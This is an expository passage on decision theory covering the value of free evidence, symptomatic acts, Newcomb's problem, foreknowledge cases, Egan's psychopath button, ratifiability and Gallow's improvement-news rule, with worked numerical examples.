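Pruss (2026) points out that in many experiments you make something happen and then observe it. Tossing a coin to see how it lands, for example, produces a toss that would not otherwise have happened. The theorem doesn't apply directly to such experiments, and Pruss found it harder than he had expected to formulate a version that does. In one of his examples, you will be able to bet tomorrow that a certain car has more than 10 gallons of petrol. Driving the car until it stops would be a bad way to prepare, because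 it would use up the petrol.

The agent must also expect to use the evidence well. Skyrms describes two people who have no reason to want an experiment. One is a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the worst act.

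However, the theorem doesn't require the evidence to make anything certain. Skyrms describes a proof by Paul Graves that the theorem holds for Jeffrey's kind of updating, and extends the result to learning that has almost no structure, such as thinking a problem over. The essential condition is a form of the Reflection principle, which requires the agent to trust the credences it expects to have later. The grower doesn't trust the credences that dinner with the charming salesman would produce, so the theorem gives no reason to accept the invitation.

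Ahmed and Salow question a less obvious assumption, that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition. They borrow an example from Timothy Williamson, in which you glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. You can judge its position only to within one place. If it points at 53, your evidence is that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. Likewise, if the number is even, you become two-thirds confident that it is odd.

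Now suppose you can pay 60 cents for either of two bets, one that returns $1 if the number is odd and one that returns $1 if it is even. Before looking, you value each bet at 50 cents, so you should buy neither. After looking, you will value one of them at about 67 cents and buy it, and it will lose. You know this in advance, so you should not look.

Ahmed and Salow argue that you can't correct for the error, even though you know that the evidence always favors the wrong answer, because you don't know exactly what your evidence is. If you knew that it was "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand points at 53. One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Another is that you would be most confident in the middle position, and if you were 80% confident in it, you would buy the winning bet and be glad that you had looked. Ahmed and Salow think a supposed platitude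 shouldn't depend on how inexact perception works, which they don't claim to settle.

### When looking is itself evidence

Almost any theory of rational choice faces these difficulties, but causal decision theory also has one of its own. The proof gives each hypothesis the same probability whether or not the agent looks. Lewis's formula does this too, and Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius have shown that the theorem holds for causal decision theory as long as looking is not evidence about the dependency hypotheses. Ordinary tests meet this condition. For example, the grower's decision to send off some leaves normally provides no new information about the trees.

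Maher describes an exception in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (1990). In a simplified version of his example, you are taking part in a psychology experiment run by Professor Finkelstein. A black box and a white box each contain a coin, and you may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up. You gain 1 if you win and lose 2 if you don't, so you should bet only if you are more than two-thirds confident of heads. You may look in the white box first, without penalty.

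Finkelstein has already predicted whether you will look. He placed the black-box coin heads up if he predicted that you would, and let's suppose that he placed it tails up otherwise. Looking is therefore a symptomatic act, because it is evidence that the coin is heads up but can't turn the coin over. You start out 50% confident that you will look and 50% confident that the black-box coin is heads up. Let's also suppose that the white-box coin is heads up with probability 2/3 if the black-box coin is heads up and 1/4 if it is tails up, so seeing the white-box coin gives you a clue about the black-box coin.

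If Finkelstein's predictions are 60% reliable, deciding to look raises your credence in heads to 0.6. You would then bet if you saw heads in the white box, which would raise your credence to 0.8, but not if you saw tails, which would lower it to 0.4. By your current credences, looking has an expected value of 0.5 × 2/3 × 1 − 0.5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.083. If you don't look, you won't bet and will get 0. Under causal decision theory, you should therefore look, even though looking is symptomatic.

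To produce a refusal, we can make the predictions 90% reliable and leave everything else as it was.

| | 60% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads after seeing heads in the white box | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Credence in heads after seeing tails in the white box | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| What you would do after looking | Bet only on seeing heads | Bet either way |
| Present value of looking | 0.083 | −0.5 |

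Now you would bet no matter what you saw. But your present credence in heads is still 0.5, so the expected value of betting is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. You can get 0 by not looking, so causal decision theory recommends that you decline free and relevant evidence.

You refuse to look because you evaluate looking by your present credences, which leave out the news that looking would bring. By the time you bet, you will have taken that news into account, so your later confidence seems excessive to you now. A bet made at a credence of 0.9 in heads has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. An opponent of the theory will say that the later credences are better because they rest on more evidence. A causal decision theorist can reply that looking does not cause the coin to be heads up, so the prospect of greater confidence is no reason to look.

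Causal decision theory's recommendation also depends on what you expect yourself to do. If you began more than about 71% confident that you would look, your credence in heads would already exceed two-thirds. Betting would then seem worthwhile, and the theory would recommend looking.

### Controlling one's later choices

Maher also proves that, under causal decision theory, free observation is always permissible if you can control your future choices. In the 90% case, you could decide now to look and to bet only if you see heads. This plan is worth 0.083 by your present credences, as before, so you should look. More generally, if you can control your future choices, you can always look and then do whatever you would have done without looking, so looking can't be worse than not looking.

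Without such control, causal decision theory can recommend against its own later use. You would want your later self to ignore the evidence your decision to look provides, but if it follows the theory, it will conditionalize on everything it knows, including the fact that it looked.

Maher shows that an agent who foresees this may even have a causal reason to take only one of Newcomb's boxes. Suppose you are 90% confident that the million is in the opaque box. After you choose but before you open anything, someone will offer you a bet that pays $5,000 if that box is empty and costs you $5,000 if it is full. If you take both boxes, you will become almost certain that the opaque box is empty and accept the bet. If you take one box, you will decline it. By your present credences, the bet is worth 0.1 × 5,000 − 0.9 × 5,000 = −$4,000. Taking both boxes gains you the usual $1,000, but you now expect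 to lose $4,000 on the bet, so taking one box is better by $3,000.

A causal agent will sometimes pay for control over its later choices. In their work on sequential decisions, Everitt and colleagues let the agent in Newcomb's problem pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the agent signs before the predictor makes its prediction, signing will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and put the million in the box. The agent will then take one box to avoid the fine and end up with $700,000. A causal agent will therefore sign if it thinks the million otherwise has a 50% chance of being there, since without the contract it would take both boxes, which it values at $501,000.

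### Requiring a ratifiable choice

Some causal decision theorists add a requirement that agents choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility supposing the agent has chosen it. They introduced this requirement to deal with choices that seem worse once made, but it also affects whether an agent may refuse free evidence.

Suppose you have chosen to look in the 90% case. Your credence in heads is then 0.9 and the bet is worth 0.7, while not looking would have led to no bet and a value of 0. Looking is therefore ratifiable. The same is true of free observation in general, by nearly the same proof as before. If A₀ is what the agent would do without looking, then

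Σ_E max_A Σ_K P(K | look) · P(E | K & look) · u(A & K) ≥ Σ_K P(K | look) · u(A₀ & K)

The left side is the value of looking and the right side is the value of not looking, both on the supposition that the agent looks. After each result the best act is at least as good as A₀, so the left side can't be smaller. The mismatch between present and later credences is gone because both sides already account for the agent having looked.

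The proof assumes that the agent satisfies Reflection, remembers whether it looked, and expects to choose the act that is best according to its later credences. It also assumes that looking doesn't change the value of any outcome and that the later acts are not evidence about the hypotheses. The last assumption holds for the bet on the coin but fails in Newcomb's problem, where the later choice is strong evidence about the prediction.

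The result also shows only that looking is permissible, because in the 90% case not looking is ratifiable too. If the agent supposes that it has chosen not to look, its credence in heads falls to 0.1, and looking would lead it into a bet worth −1.7. An agent that regards every ratifiable act as permissible may do either. But if it must choose whichever ratifiable act has the highest causal expected utility by its present credences, it will still refuse to look. Another drawback of requiring ratifiability is that in some problems no act is ratifiable, so the agent can't avoid doing something impermissible.

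### An offer to look into the opaque box

Under evidential decision theory, it can be rational to refuse free evidence even when choosing to look is not itself a sign of a bad outcome. Skyrms imagines that the experimenter in Newcomb's problem offers an evidential agent a peek under the opaque box and tells it that the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. The agent knows that it would take both boxes after peeking, whatever it saw. It turns down the offer because taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

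Everitt and colleagues work through a numerical version. The agent first decides whether to look and then takes one box or both. It considers the box equally likely to be full or empty and expects the predictor to be wrong 1% of the time. The decision to look is not evidence of whether the box is full, because the agent is equally likely to look in either case.

An evidential agent can be action-evidential, treating only its next act as evidence, or policy-evidential, treating its whole plan as evidence. The values below are in dollars.

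| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The causal agent will take both boxes whether or not it looks, so it values looking and not looking equally. This agrees with the theorem that free evidence is worth nothing if it can't change the agent's choice.

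Both evidential agents prefer not to look. Once an agent has seen what is in the box, its choice can't provide further evidence about the contents. Two-boxing then yields $1,000 more whatever the agent has seen, so even an evidential agent would take both boxes. The policy-evidential agent would be just as happy to look and then take one box, but it knows it wouldn't carry out this plan.

The table also shows that an action-evidential agent, given a choice between looking for free and paying not to look, would pay up to $489,000 not to look, the difference between $990,000 and $501,000. The policy-evidential agent would pay more, up to $979,000, because it treats its plan to look and take both boxes as evidence that the box is already empty.

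Causal decision theorists can treat the agent's refusal to look in the opaque box as another case of managing the news. The agent would pay a fortune to avoid learning something it considers relevant to its choice, even though looking would not remove any money from the box. An evidential decision theorist can reply that the agent wants to avoid the choice it would make after looking, rather than the information itself. It would take both boxes, and agents who do that usually find the opaque one empty.

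Ahmed and Salow would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. They hold that looking is rational if and only if it does this. The grower's test does, because the grower will spray after a bad result but not a clean one. But looking into the opaque box wouldn't affect the choice, since both kinds of agent would take both boxes whatever they saw.

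### Whether only causal decision theory values information

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Nielsen shows in *Only CDT values knowledge* (2024) that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. This claim is stronger than Skyrms's observation that evidential decision theory can fail to do so, because it also covers rival theories that nobody has yet proposed.

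A simple argument makes the claim plausible, at least for theories that evaluate acts by weighted averages. Suppose such a theory gives K1 a weight of 0.6 and K2 a weight of 0.4 when evaluating act A, but reverses these weights when evaluating act B.

| | K1 | K2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 101 | 1 |

The theory assigns A a value of 60 and B a value of 0.4 × 101 + 0.6 × 1 = 41, so an agent who follows the theory will do A. If the agent could first look to see which hypothesis is true, it would do B in either case, because B is better by 1 under both. The agent knows this, so if it gives the plan "look, then do B" the same weights as B itself, it values looking at 41 and refuses to look, because 41 is less than the 60 it assigns to A.

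Whenever the weights for two acts differ, even slightly, we can construct a case like this by making B's advantage small enough. Evidential decision theory has this problem because its weights are the probabilities P(K | A), which change with the act. Causal decision theory avoids it by using the same P(K) for every act.

Finkelstein's subject follows causal decision theory and still refuses to look, which seems to conflict with Maher's result. The subject's weights are the same for betting and not betting at any one time, but the decision to look changes them. The subject gives heads a weight of 0.5 beforehand and 0.9 after deciding to look, even before seeing the coin in the white box. The claim that causal decision theory respects the value of information must therefore exclude cases where looking is itself evidence about the hypotheses, or assume that the agent controls its later choices.

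The theories still differ under the first restriction. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, looking into the opaque box isn't evidence about its contents, yet both evidential agents refuse to look. A causal agent never has to refuse free evidence under these conditions, provided that it will use the evidence as the theorem assumes. If looking is symptomatic, a causal agent may refuse too, and someone who thinks a rational agent should always accept free evidence would have an objection to both theories.

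## Evidence about the outcome or the choice that arrives before the act

The grower learns the trees' current condition from the leaf test. An agent with a reliable source of news from the future could also learn how its own act will turn out. An agent that is still deciding can learn from noticing which way it is leaning, if its choice would be a sign of something it cares about. With either of these last two kinds of evidence, causal decision theory's advice can depend on what the agent expects to do.

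### Inadmissible evidence

Foreknowledge came up in Lewis's work on chance. His Principal Principle holds that if you know an event's chance, your credence in the event should normally equal it. So if you know a coin is fair, you should be 50% confident of heads. He made an exception for what he called inadmissible evidence, which is information about the outcome of a chance process that doesn't come by way of the chances. A report from a time traveler or a crystal ball would qualify. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) quotes Lewis as calling it an "obvious blunder" to remain 50% confident of heads if you know that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses.

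Ned Hall, whose work on chance Price draws on, points out that it is enough for an agent to have reasonable grounds for believing in a crystal ball, even if none exists.

Lewis set these cases aside when he presented his version of causal decision theory. He had no firm views about them and thought them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". According to Price, Lewis wrote to Rabinowicz in 1982 that it was completely unclear to him what an agent in such a case should do.

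### Price's charge against Lewis

Price argues that Lewis's views on evidence and on choice conflict in these cases. In his example, you can bet on a coin you know to be fair.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Based on the coin's chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails is worth $25. But a trustworthy informant with a crystal ball tells you that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when you bet on it. Based on that figure, a bet on heads is worth $1 and a bet on tails is worth $49.50.

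If you have to bet, Lewis's formula recommends tails, because you are certain to bet and so your credence in heads is 0.01. But suppose you may also decline to bet and receive nothing. The informant's figure now gives you only a credence in heads conditional on betting. Lewis insisted on unconditional credences, since with conditional ones the act's value as news would again affect the recommendation. Price takes the unconditional credence in heads to be 0.5, and on that figure Lewis's formula recommends heads.

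Price thinks this leaves Lewis without a good answer. If he recommends heads in both versions, he ignores inadmissible evidence that he said should guide our credences. If he recommends tails in both, he abandons his own formula. And if he recommends tails when you must bet but heads when you may decline, then adding an option that nobody would want reverses his ranking of the other two.

A causal decision theorist could question the 0.5. Your unconditional credence in heads should be an average of 0.01 (if you bet) and 0.5 (if you don't), weighted by how likely you think you are to bet. Betting on tails is better if your credence in heads is below 1/3, which it will be if you are more than about 34% confident that you will bet. Price says it is obvious that a rational agent will bet, because the bet costs nothing. An agent who expects to bet can therefore follow Lewis's formula and choose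 tails in both versions. This reply assumes that agents can have credences about what they will do. Price accepts the view that agents can't have such credences while deliberating, so he would presumably reject the reply.

Price also describes a version that looks just like Newcomb's problem. A fair coin tossed at midnight determines whether the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 (tails) or nothing (heads). The crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails in 99% of cases where people take one box and heads in 99% of cases where they take both. Price recommends taking one box.

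Price's argument builds on Hall's account of chance. Hall treats chance as an expert whose opinions already take all our evidence into account, so no evidence is inadmissible. On this account, if a crystal ball reliably predicts tails, the chance of tails was never 50%. Price proposes treating causation the same way. On his view, an outcome causally depends on an act if and only if an expert would treat the act as evidence about the outcome when working out the news value of doing it. How the coin lands then causally depends on how many boxes you take, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one.

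Price can still deny that people can rid themselves of a harmful gene by giving up smoking, because he holds that a smoker who treats the choice to smoke as evidence of the gene is mistaken about the evidence. But a two-boxer can object that only the word we use for the coin's relation to the choice has changed. Price replies that we may keep the ordinary notion of causation, but that rational choice then follows the evidence and not the causes, just as Lewis said that credence follows the evidence and not the chances. Two-boxers deny the parallel because when you adjust your credence to what a crystal ball shows, you are trying to believe what is true, whereas a one-boxer gives up $1,000 without changing what is in the other box.

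### A bet you know you will lose

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problems for causal decision theory. In one apparent counterexample, you are offered a bet that costs $50 and returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, so you would either gain $100 or lose $50. Before you decide, an oracle with reliable news from the future tells you that the coin will land tails.

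1. The coin is fair, so its chance of landing heads is still 50%.
2. The probability that the coin would land heads if you bet is equal to its chance of landing heads if you bet.
3. Betting therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25, while declining has 0.
4. Causal decision theory requires you to choose the act with the higher expected utility.
5. So causal decision theory requires you to make a bet that you know you will lose.

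Everyone in this debate agrees that betting would be foolish. Jack Spencer and some others reject the first premise because they think if you know the coin will land tails, the chance of heads can't be 50%. Gallow accepts the first premise and rejects the second. Suppose you turn down a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. It seems certain, not just 50% likely, that you would have won if you had bet. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser made this observation about ordinary coins, with no oracle involved. Your bet doesn't affect the toss, so when we imagine you betting, we keep the result of the toss the same.

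Gallow generalizes this into a principle, Causal Independence, on which anything that doesn't depend causally on your choice would have been the same if you had chosen differently. A coin that is going to land tails would therefore still land tails if you bet on it, so betting is worth −50 and you should decline.

Strong Centering, a weaker principle, would not be enough. It requires only that if you actually bet, what would happen if you bet is what does happen. If *c* is your credence that you will bet, betting is then worth −50*c* + 25(1 − *c*), or 25 − 75*c*. The bet would therefore be attractive to anyone with *c* below 1/3, even though they know it would lose.

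Gallow's reply places the problem in the account of what would happen under each act rather than in the rule for choosing. This helps causal decision theory in general, but Lewis's version, as Gallow reads it, satisfies the second premise and so has to change.

### Foreknowledge of something the act affects

Causal Independence doesn't help if the agent has foreknowledge of an event that the act influences. Suppose a crystal ball shows the grower that this year's crop will survive. The crop may survive because the grower will spray it, so it may be a mistake to conclude that spraying would waste 10.

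The news rules out K3 and the combination of K1 with not spraying. If the grower's credence in spraying was *s* before the news, and spraying gave no evidence about which hypothesis is true, the grower's credence in K1 is now *s*/(1 + *s*).

| Earlier credence in spraying | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New credence in K1 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Value of spraying | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Value of not spraying | 95.2 | 66.7 | 52.6 |

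Under causal decision theory, the grower should therefore spray if *s* was above 1/9 and not spray if it was lower. An evidential decision theorist would leave the trees unsprayed whatever the value of *s*, because a surviving crop is worth 100 if unsprayed and 90 if sprayed.

Adam Bales's 2016 paper *The pauper's problem* is named after a case like the following. A pauper, about to go into battle, can spend his life's savings on armor that would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90%. An oracle then tells him that he will survive. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow sets the utility of surviving at 10 and that of keeping the savings at 1. If *c* is the pauper's credence that he will buy the armor, buying it is worth 9 + *c* and not buying it is worth 11 − 9*c*, so he should buy it if he is more than 20% confident that he will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,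 Bales argues that causal decision theory can accommodate foreknowledge of chance events without Price's blend of causal and evidential reasoning.

Causal decision theory's advice can also go against what you expect to do. Suppose you must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two-thirds of the time, or a white one, which lands tails two-thirds of the time. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white one, you win and lose nothing. An oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails. Gallow calculates that flipping the black coin is worth 30 − 120*c* dollars, where *c* is your credence that you will flip it. The theory therefore advises flipping the white coin if *c* is above 25% and the black coin if *c* is below 25%.

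Gallow argues that you know only that the coin you actually flip will land tails, not that the black coin would land tails whatever you do, so the oracle's report doesn't make it obvious that you should avoid the black coin. If you flip the white coin, the report was about that coin and is not evidence of how the black one would have landed, and you will have turned down a bet with an average gain of $30.

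Gallow dislikes advice that depends on the agent's predictions, but argues that the problem is old and has nothing to do with foreknowledge, since ordinary predictions about an agent can produce it too.

Hitchcock's solution changes the order of the calculation. A causal agent ordinarily updates on all its evidence and then works out what each act would cause. Hitchcock first works out what each act would cause and then updates on the foreknowledge. The two methods disagree about a case in which Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister and coal for the other. You can put a decorative sticker on either present, and an oracle tells you that the present you will put it on contains the toy. Hitchcock's method recommends putting the sticker on your own present, because the oracle's statement rules out your doing that and getting coal. But the sticker doesn't affect the contents, so Gallow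 sees this as the same mistake that one-boxers make. Hitchcock's method would also recommend that the grower with the crystal ball not spray, however likely the pests were.

Knowing in advance what you will choose doesn't excuse a bad choice. Suppose you can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take $1. Gallow says you should still take $100. If you firmly intended to take it, you would have good reason to think that the oracle had made a mistake or that you had misheard. Similarly, knowing that you will sleep through an important meeting doesn't make it reasonable to stay in bed.

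### Egan's button

An agent can get evidence from its own choice without an oracle. In 2007 Andy Egan published several cases meant as counterexamples to causal decision theory. In the best known, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure he isn't a psychopath, but he is also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

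To see the difficulty, we can use some made-up utilities. Suppose pressing the button gains Paul 10 if he is not a psychopath and costs him 100 if he is, because he dies. Doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

At a credence of 0.05, pressing the button is worth 4.5, so under causal decision theory it seems Paul should press it. But if his credence rose to 0.9 once he decided to press, pressing would be worth −89. The value changes sign at a credence of 1/11, or about 0.09.

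Egan thinks that pressing the button is clearly irrational and that causal decision theory wrongly recommends it. Evidential decision theory avoids this result because it assigns pressing a value of −89 from the start. But Egan isn't arguing for evidential decision theory, because he accepts that agents should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Deliberating until the evidence runs out

James Joyce replied in a 2012 paper, *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, that Egan stops Paul's deliberation too early. On Joyce's view, an agent must consider all the free evidence about what its acts would cause before choosing. When Paul calculates that pressing is worth 4.5, he becomes more inclined to press, and this inclination is free evidence that he is a psychopath.

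Suppose Paul's credence in being a psychopath would be 0.9 if he decided to press and 0.02 if he decided not to. His credence of 0.05 then means he is about 3% confident that he will press.

- While his credence in being a psychopath is below 1/11, pressing looks better, so he becomes more confident that he will press, and this raises the credence.
- If the credence goes above 1/11, pressing looks worse, so he becomes less confident that he will press, and the credence falls.
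- When he is about 8% confident of pressing, his credence in being a psychopath is exactly 1/11. Both acts are worth 0, and further deliberation gives him no reason to move either way.

Joyce holds that what Paul may do depends only on his evaluation at this last stage. The acts are then equally good, so the theory permits Paul to press the button but no longer requires him to. People who share Egan's judgment will probably find this unsatisfactory.

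Frank Arntzenius had proposed a similar theory in 2008, but he and Joyce disagree about the importance of regret. Arntzenius thinks a rational agent should not be able to foresee regretting its decision. He would have Paul settle on a mixed decision, pressing with a probability of about 8%. Making this decision gives Paul no new evidence about whether he is a psychopath, so he has no reason to regret it, though he might well feel regret when he finds out which act it led to.

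Joyce thinks a rational agent may do something it knows it will regret. If Paul presses the button, he will become 90% confident that he is a psychopath and wish he hadn't pressed it. But he can't have that evidence while the choice is still open. On Joyce's view, he is rational if he maximizes expected utility using all the evidence he has, before he acts, about what his acts would cause.

### A choice with no stable answer

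If Paul decides to press the button, pressing is worth −89 and doing nothing looks better. If he decides to do nothing, his credence that he is a psychopath falls to 0.02, so pressing is worth 7.8 and looks better. Neither act is therefore ratifiable. The same is true in Death in Damascus, an older case that Gibbard and Harper introduced in the 1970s. You must go to either Aleppo or Damascus, and Death has predicted which you will choose and is waiting there. If you go to the other city, you will live.

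Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, gives Death a tendency to guess Damascus. If you go to Damascus, there is a 90% chance that Death is there, while if you go to Aleppo, there is only a 60% chance that Death is there. Living is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If *a* is your credence that you will go to Aleppo, then

- U(Aleppo) = 9 − 5*a*
- U(Damascus) = 1 + 5*a*

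Aleppo is better while *a*, your confidence that you will go there, is below 0.8, and Damascus is better when it is above 0.8. So if you follow the theory and set off for Aleppo, Damascus becomes the better choice, and if you then set off for Damascus, Aleppo becomes better again. If you deliberate as Joyce recommends, you will end up 80% confident of going to Aleppo, with each city worth 5.

Gallow objects to how predictable the change of advice is. You already knew before deciding that choosing Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there, so a good theory would have taken this into account before advising you to go. But Gallow also thinks causal decision theory is right that, if you are on the road to Aleppo, you should believe that going to Damascus would probably save your life.

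### A choice that is evidence in its own favor

The opposite can happen if you want the prediction to be right. Gallow replaces Death with a fairy godmother who leaves a cake in the city where she predicts you will go, with the same 60% and 90% reliability. If cake is worth 10, the values of the two cities are reversed, so Aleppo is worth 1 + 5*a* and Damascus is worth 9 − 5*a*. According to causal decision theory, someone who is 85% confident of going to Aleppo ought to go there. But if that person decided on Damascus instead, Damascus would immediately become the right choice under the theory.

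*An odd decision theory* (Pruss, 2025) describes a similar case involving ice cream. You can try only one of two strange flavors, A or B, and you can't tell which you would like. A gene that will one day cause a horrible death makes people likely to choose A, and people without the gene are likely to choose B. Everyone with the gene enjoys A and dislikes B, and everyone without it enjoys B and dislikes A. The pleasures and displeasures are all equally strong. You have a 3/4 chance of having the gene.

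Evidential decision theory recommends B, because choosing B is evidence that you will escape the horrible death. Causal decision theory recommends A, because you probably have the gene and so would enjoy A. If the pleasure is worth 1 and the displeasure −1, A is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and B is worth −0.5. The gene's effect on how you die is the same whichever flavor you choose, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

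Pruss thinks the causal recommendation isn't quite right either. If you choose A, you will take this as a sign that you have the gene, and if you choose B, you will take it as a sign that you don't. Either way, you will then be glad you chose as you did, so neither choice seems wrong.

The 3/4 probability that you have the gene may already reflect a prediction of your choice. Suppose 90% of people who choose A have the gene, compared with 10% of those who choose B. You can then be 75% confident of having it only if you are about 81% confident of choosing A. In effect, causal decision theory recommends A because you expect to choose it.

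Pruss suggests instead that an option is permissible if causal decision theory would permit it using the credences you would have on choosing it. This is essentially a ratifiability requirement. It permits either flavor and recommends two-boxing against a fallible predictor. But it permits neither city in Death in Damascus, and Pruss admits it is weird for a theory to permit nothing. He also says an option is required if no alternative is permissible, which would make both cities required though neither is permissible.

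Gallow uses an example of Skyrms's to show that an agent can give up a lot of money by choosing a ratifiable option. In it, you must choose one of three shells, and a perfect predictor has put the money under two of them.

| | Predicted F | Predicted G | Predicted H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take F | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Take G | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Take H | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only F is ratifiable, because if you take G or H, you will know that there was an extra dollar under the other. But you will get $9 if you take either of those, and $1 if you insist on a ratifiable act.

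### Whether agents can predict their own choices

These calculations all give agents credences about what they are going to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, so agents can't have such credences while they are still deciding. He therefore rejected both Jeffrey's evidential theory and Joyce's causal theory, and he thought that Newcomb's problem depends on a mistaken assignment of probabilities to the agent's acts.

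One of Joyce's two answers is that causal decision theory doesn't need credences about the agent's own acts. The evidential formula's P(S | A) is normally defined as P(S & A)/P(A), which requires a probability for the act, but the causal formula's P(A > S) doesn't require one.

Joyce also answers that a deliberating agent can have credences about its own acts. One reason to doubt this is that we often measure credences by the bets a person would accept, and this method doesn't work for the person's own acts. Offering Paul a large prize for pressing the button, for example, may change what he does. But that is a fault in the measurement, much as a thermometer can slightly change the temperature of the liquid it measures.

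Joyce adds that an agent who sees itself as free doesn't have to base its credences about its own acts on its past behavior. If you have ordered coffee every morning for a year but now decide on tea, you may be confident that you will order tea, because your decision is good evidence of what you will do.

The first answer is enough for the orchard, where the grower's choice is normally not evidence about the hypotheses, but it is less helpful for Egan's button. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is an average of 0.9 and 0.02, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to press. The sign of the expected utility depends on this average, and nothing determines the average if he has no credence about pressing. So if Levi is right, causal decision theory may have no definite advice for Paul. Joyce's account of deliberation requires the second answer, because in that account Paul repeatedly revises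 his credence about what he will do.

### News about improvement

Gallow proposes a revision of causal decision theory that makes its advice independent of how likely the agent thinks each act is. Gallow agrees that agents shouldn't choose an act because it is good news about how things already are. But an act can also be evidence about how much good it will do compared with the alternative, and Gallow thinks agents should take this evidence into account.

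Let U_A(B) be the causal expected utility that act B would have if the agent learned that it had chosen A. In a choice between two acts, the improvement news of A is

I_A(A, B) = U_A(A) − U_A(B)

The improvement news of act A over act B is how much better than B the agent would expect A to be, supposing it had chosen A. The agent should prefer the act with the higher improvement news. In Death in Damascus, someone who has chosen Aleppo values it at 4 and Damascus at 6, so the improvement news of Aleppo is −2. Someone who has chosen Damascus values it at 1 and Aleppo at 9, so the improvement news of Damascus is −8. Both values are negative, but Aleppo's is higher, so the agent should go to Aleppo and not turn around.

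| Choice | Improvement news | Preferred act |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Aleppo −2, Damascus −8 | Aleppo |
| Cake in Damascus | Aleppo 2, Damascus 8 | Damascus |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes 1,000, one box −1,000 | Both boxes |
| Egan's button | Pressing −89, not pressing −7.8 | Not pressing |
| Two ice creams | A 1.6, B 1.6 | Either |

The last two rows apply Gallow's rule to the figures used above for Paul and the ice cream. The rule gives Egan's verdict that Paul shouldn't press the button and Pruss's verdict that either flavor is fine. It uses only credences conditional on the acts, so the agent's prior confidence of choosing each act doesn't matter. The rule therefore works even if Levi is right that deliberating agents have no unconditional credences about which act they will choose, provided they can still have the conditional ones.

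With three or more acts, comparing them in pairs can produce a cycle. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent has a reason of strength 115 to prefer box P to box Q, one of strength 80 to prefer Q to R, and one of strength 15 to prefer R to P, where the strength of a reason is the difference between the two acts' improvement news. Gallow's solution is to accept the strongest preferences first and discard any that would complete a cycle, so the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R. With the three shells, an agent who follows this method is indifferent between G and H and prefers both to F.

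Many causal decision theorists will find one implication of the method hard to accept. Suppose a predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you won't point to. She is always right if you point with your left hand, but no better than chance if you point with your right. Pointing with your right hand costs $1. Wherever the money is, pointing to a box with your left hand gets you $1 more than pointing to the same box with your right. Yet people who use their left hand always get nothing, while those who use their right get $49 on average.

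Under Gallow's method, the agent should use the right hand, so the method sometimes recommends a dominated act. Gallow accepts this and suggests that the dominance principle is wrong in such cases. This doesn't commit Gallow to one-boxing, because someone who has chosen one box still expects to be $1,000 worse off than if they had taken both. But a causal decision theorist who adopts the method can no longer defend two-boxing simply by saying that a rational agent never chooses a dominated act.

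## Observed and unobserved results after the act

If the grower sprays and a frost kills the crop anyway, spraying was still the right choice. But the grower can use the loss as evidence when deciding what to do next year.

### The orchard's second season

How much the grower learns depends on how stable the orchard's conditions are from year to year. If fungus and frost occurred at random each year, with chances the grower already knew, this year's harvest would not help predict next year's. Let's assume that whichever of K1, K2 and K3 is true this year will also be true next year, and that the grower's choice was not a symptom of any of them. Conditionalizing on the result then gives these figures for next year.

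| This year | K1 | K2 | K3 | Value of spraying | Value of not spraying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprayed, survived | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| Sprayed, lost | 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Unsprayed, survived | 0 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Unsprayed, lost | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 56.7 | 0 |

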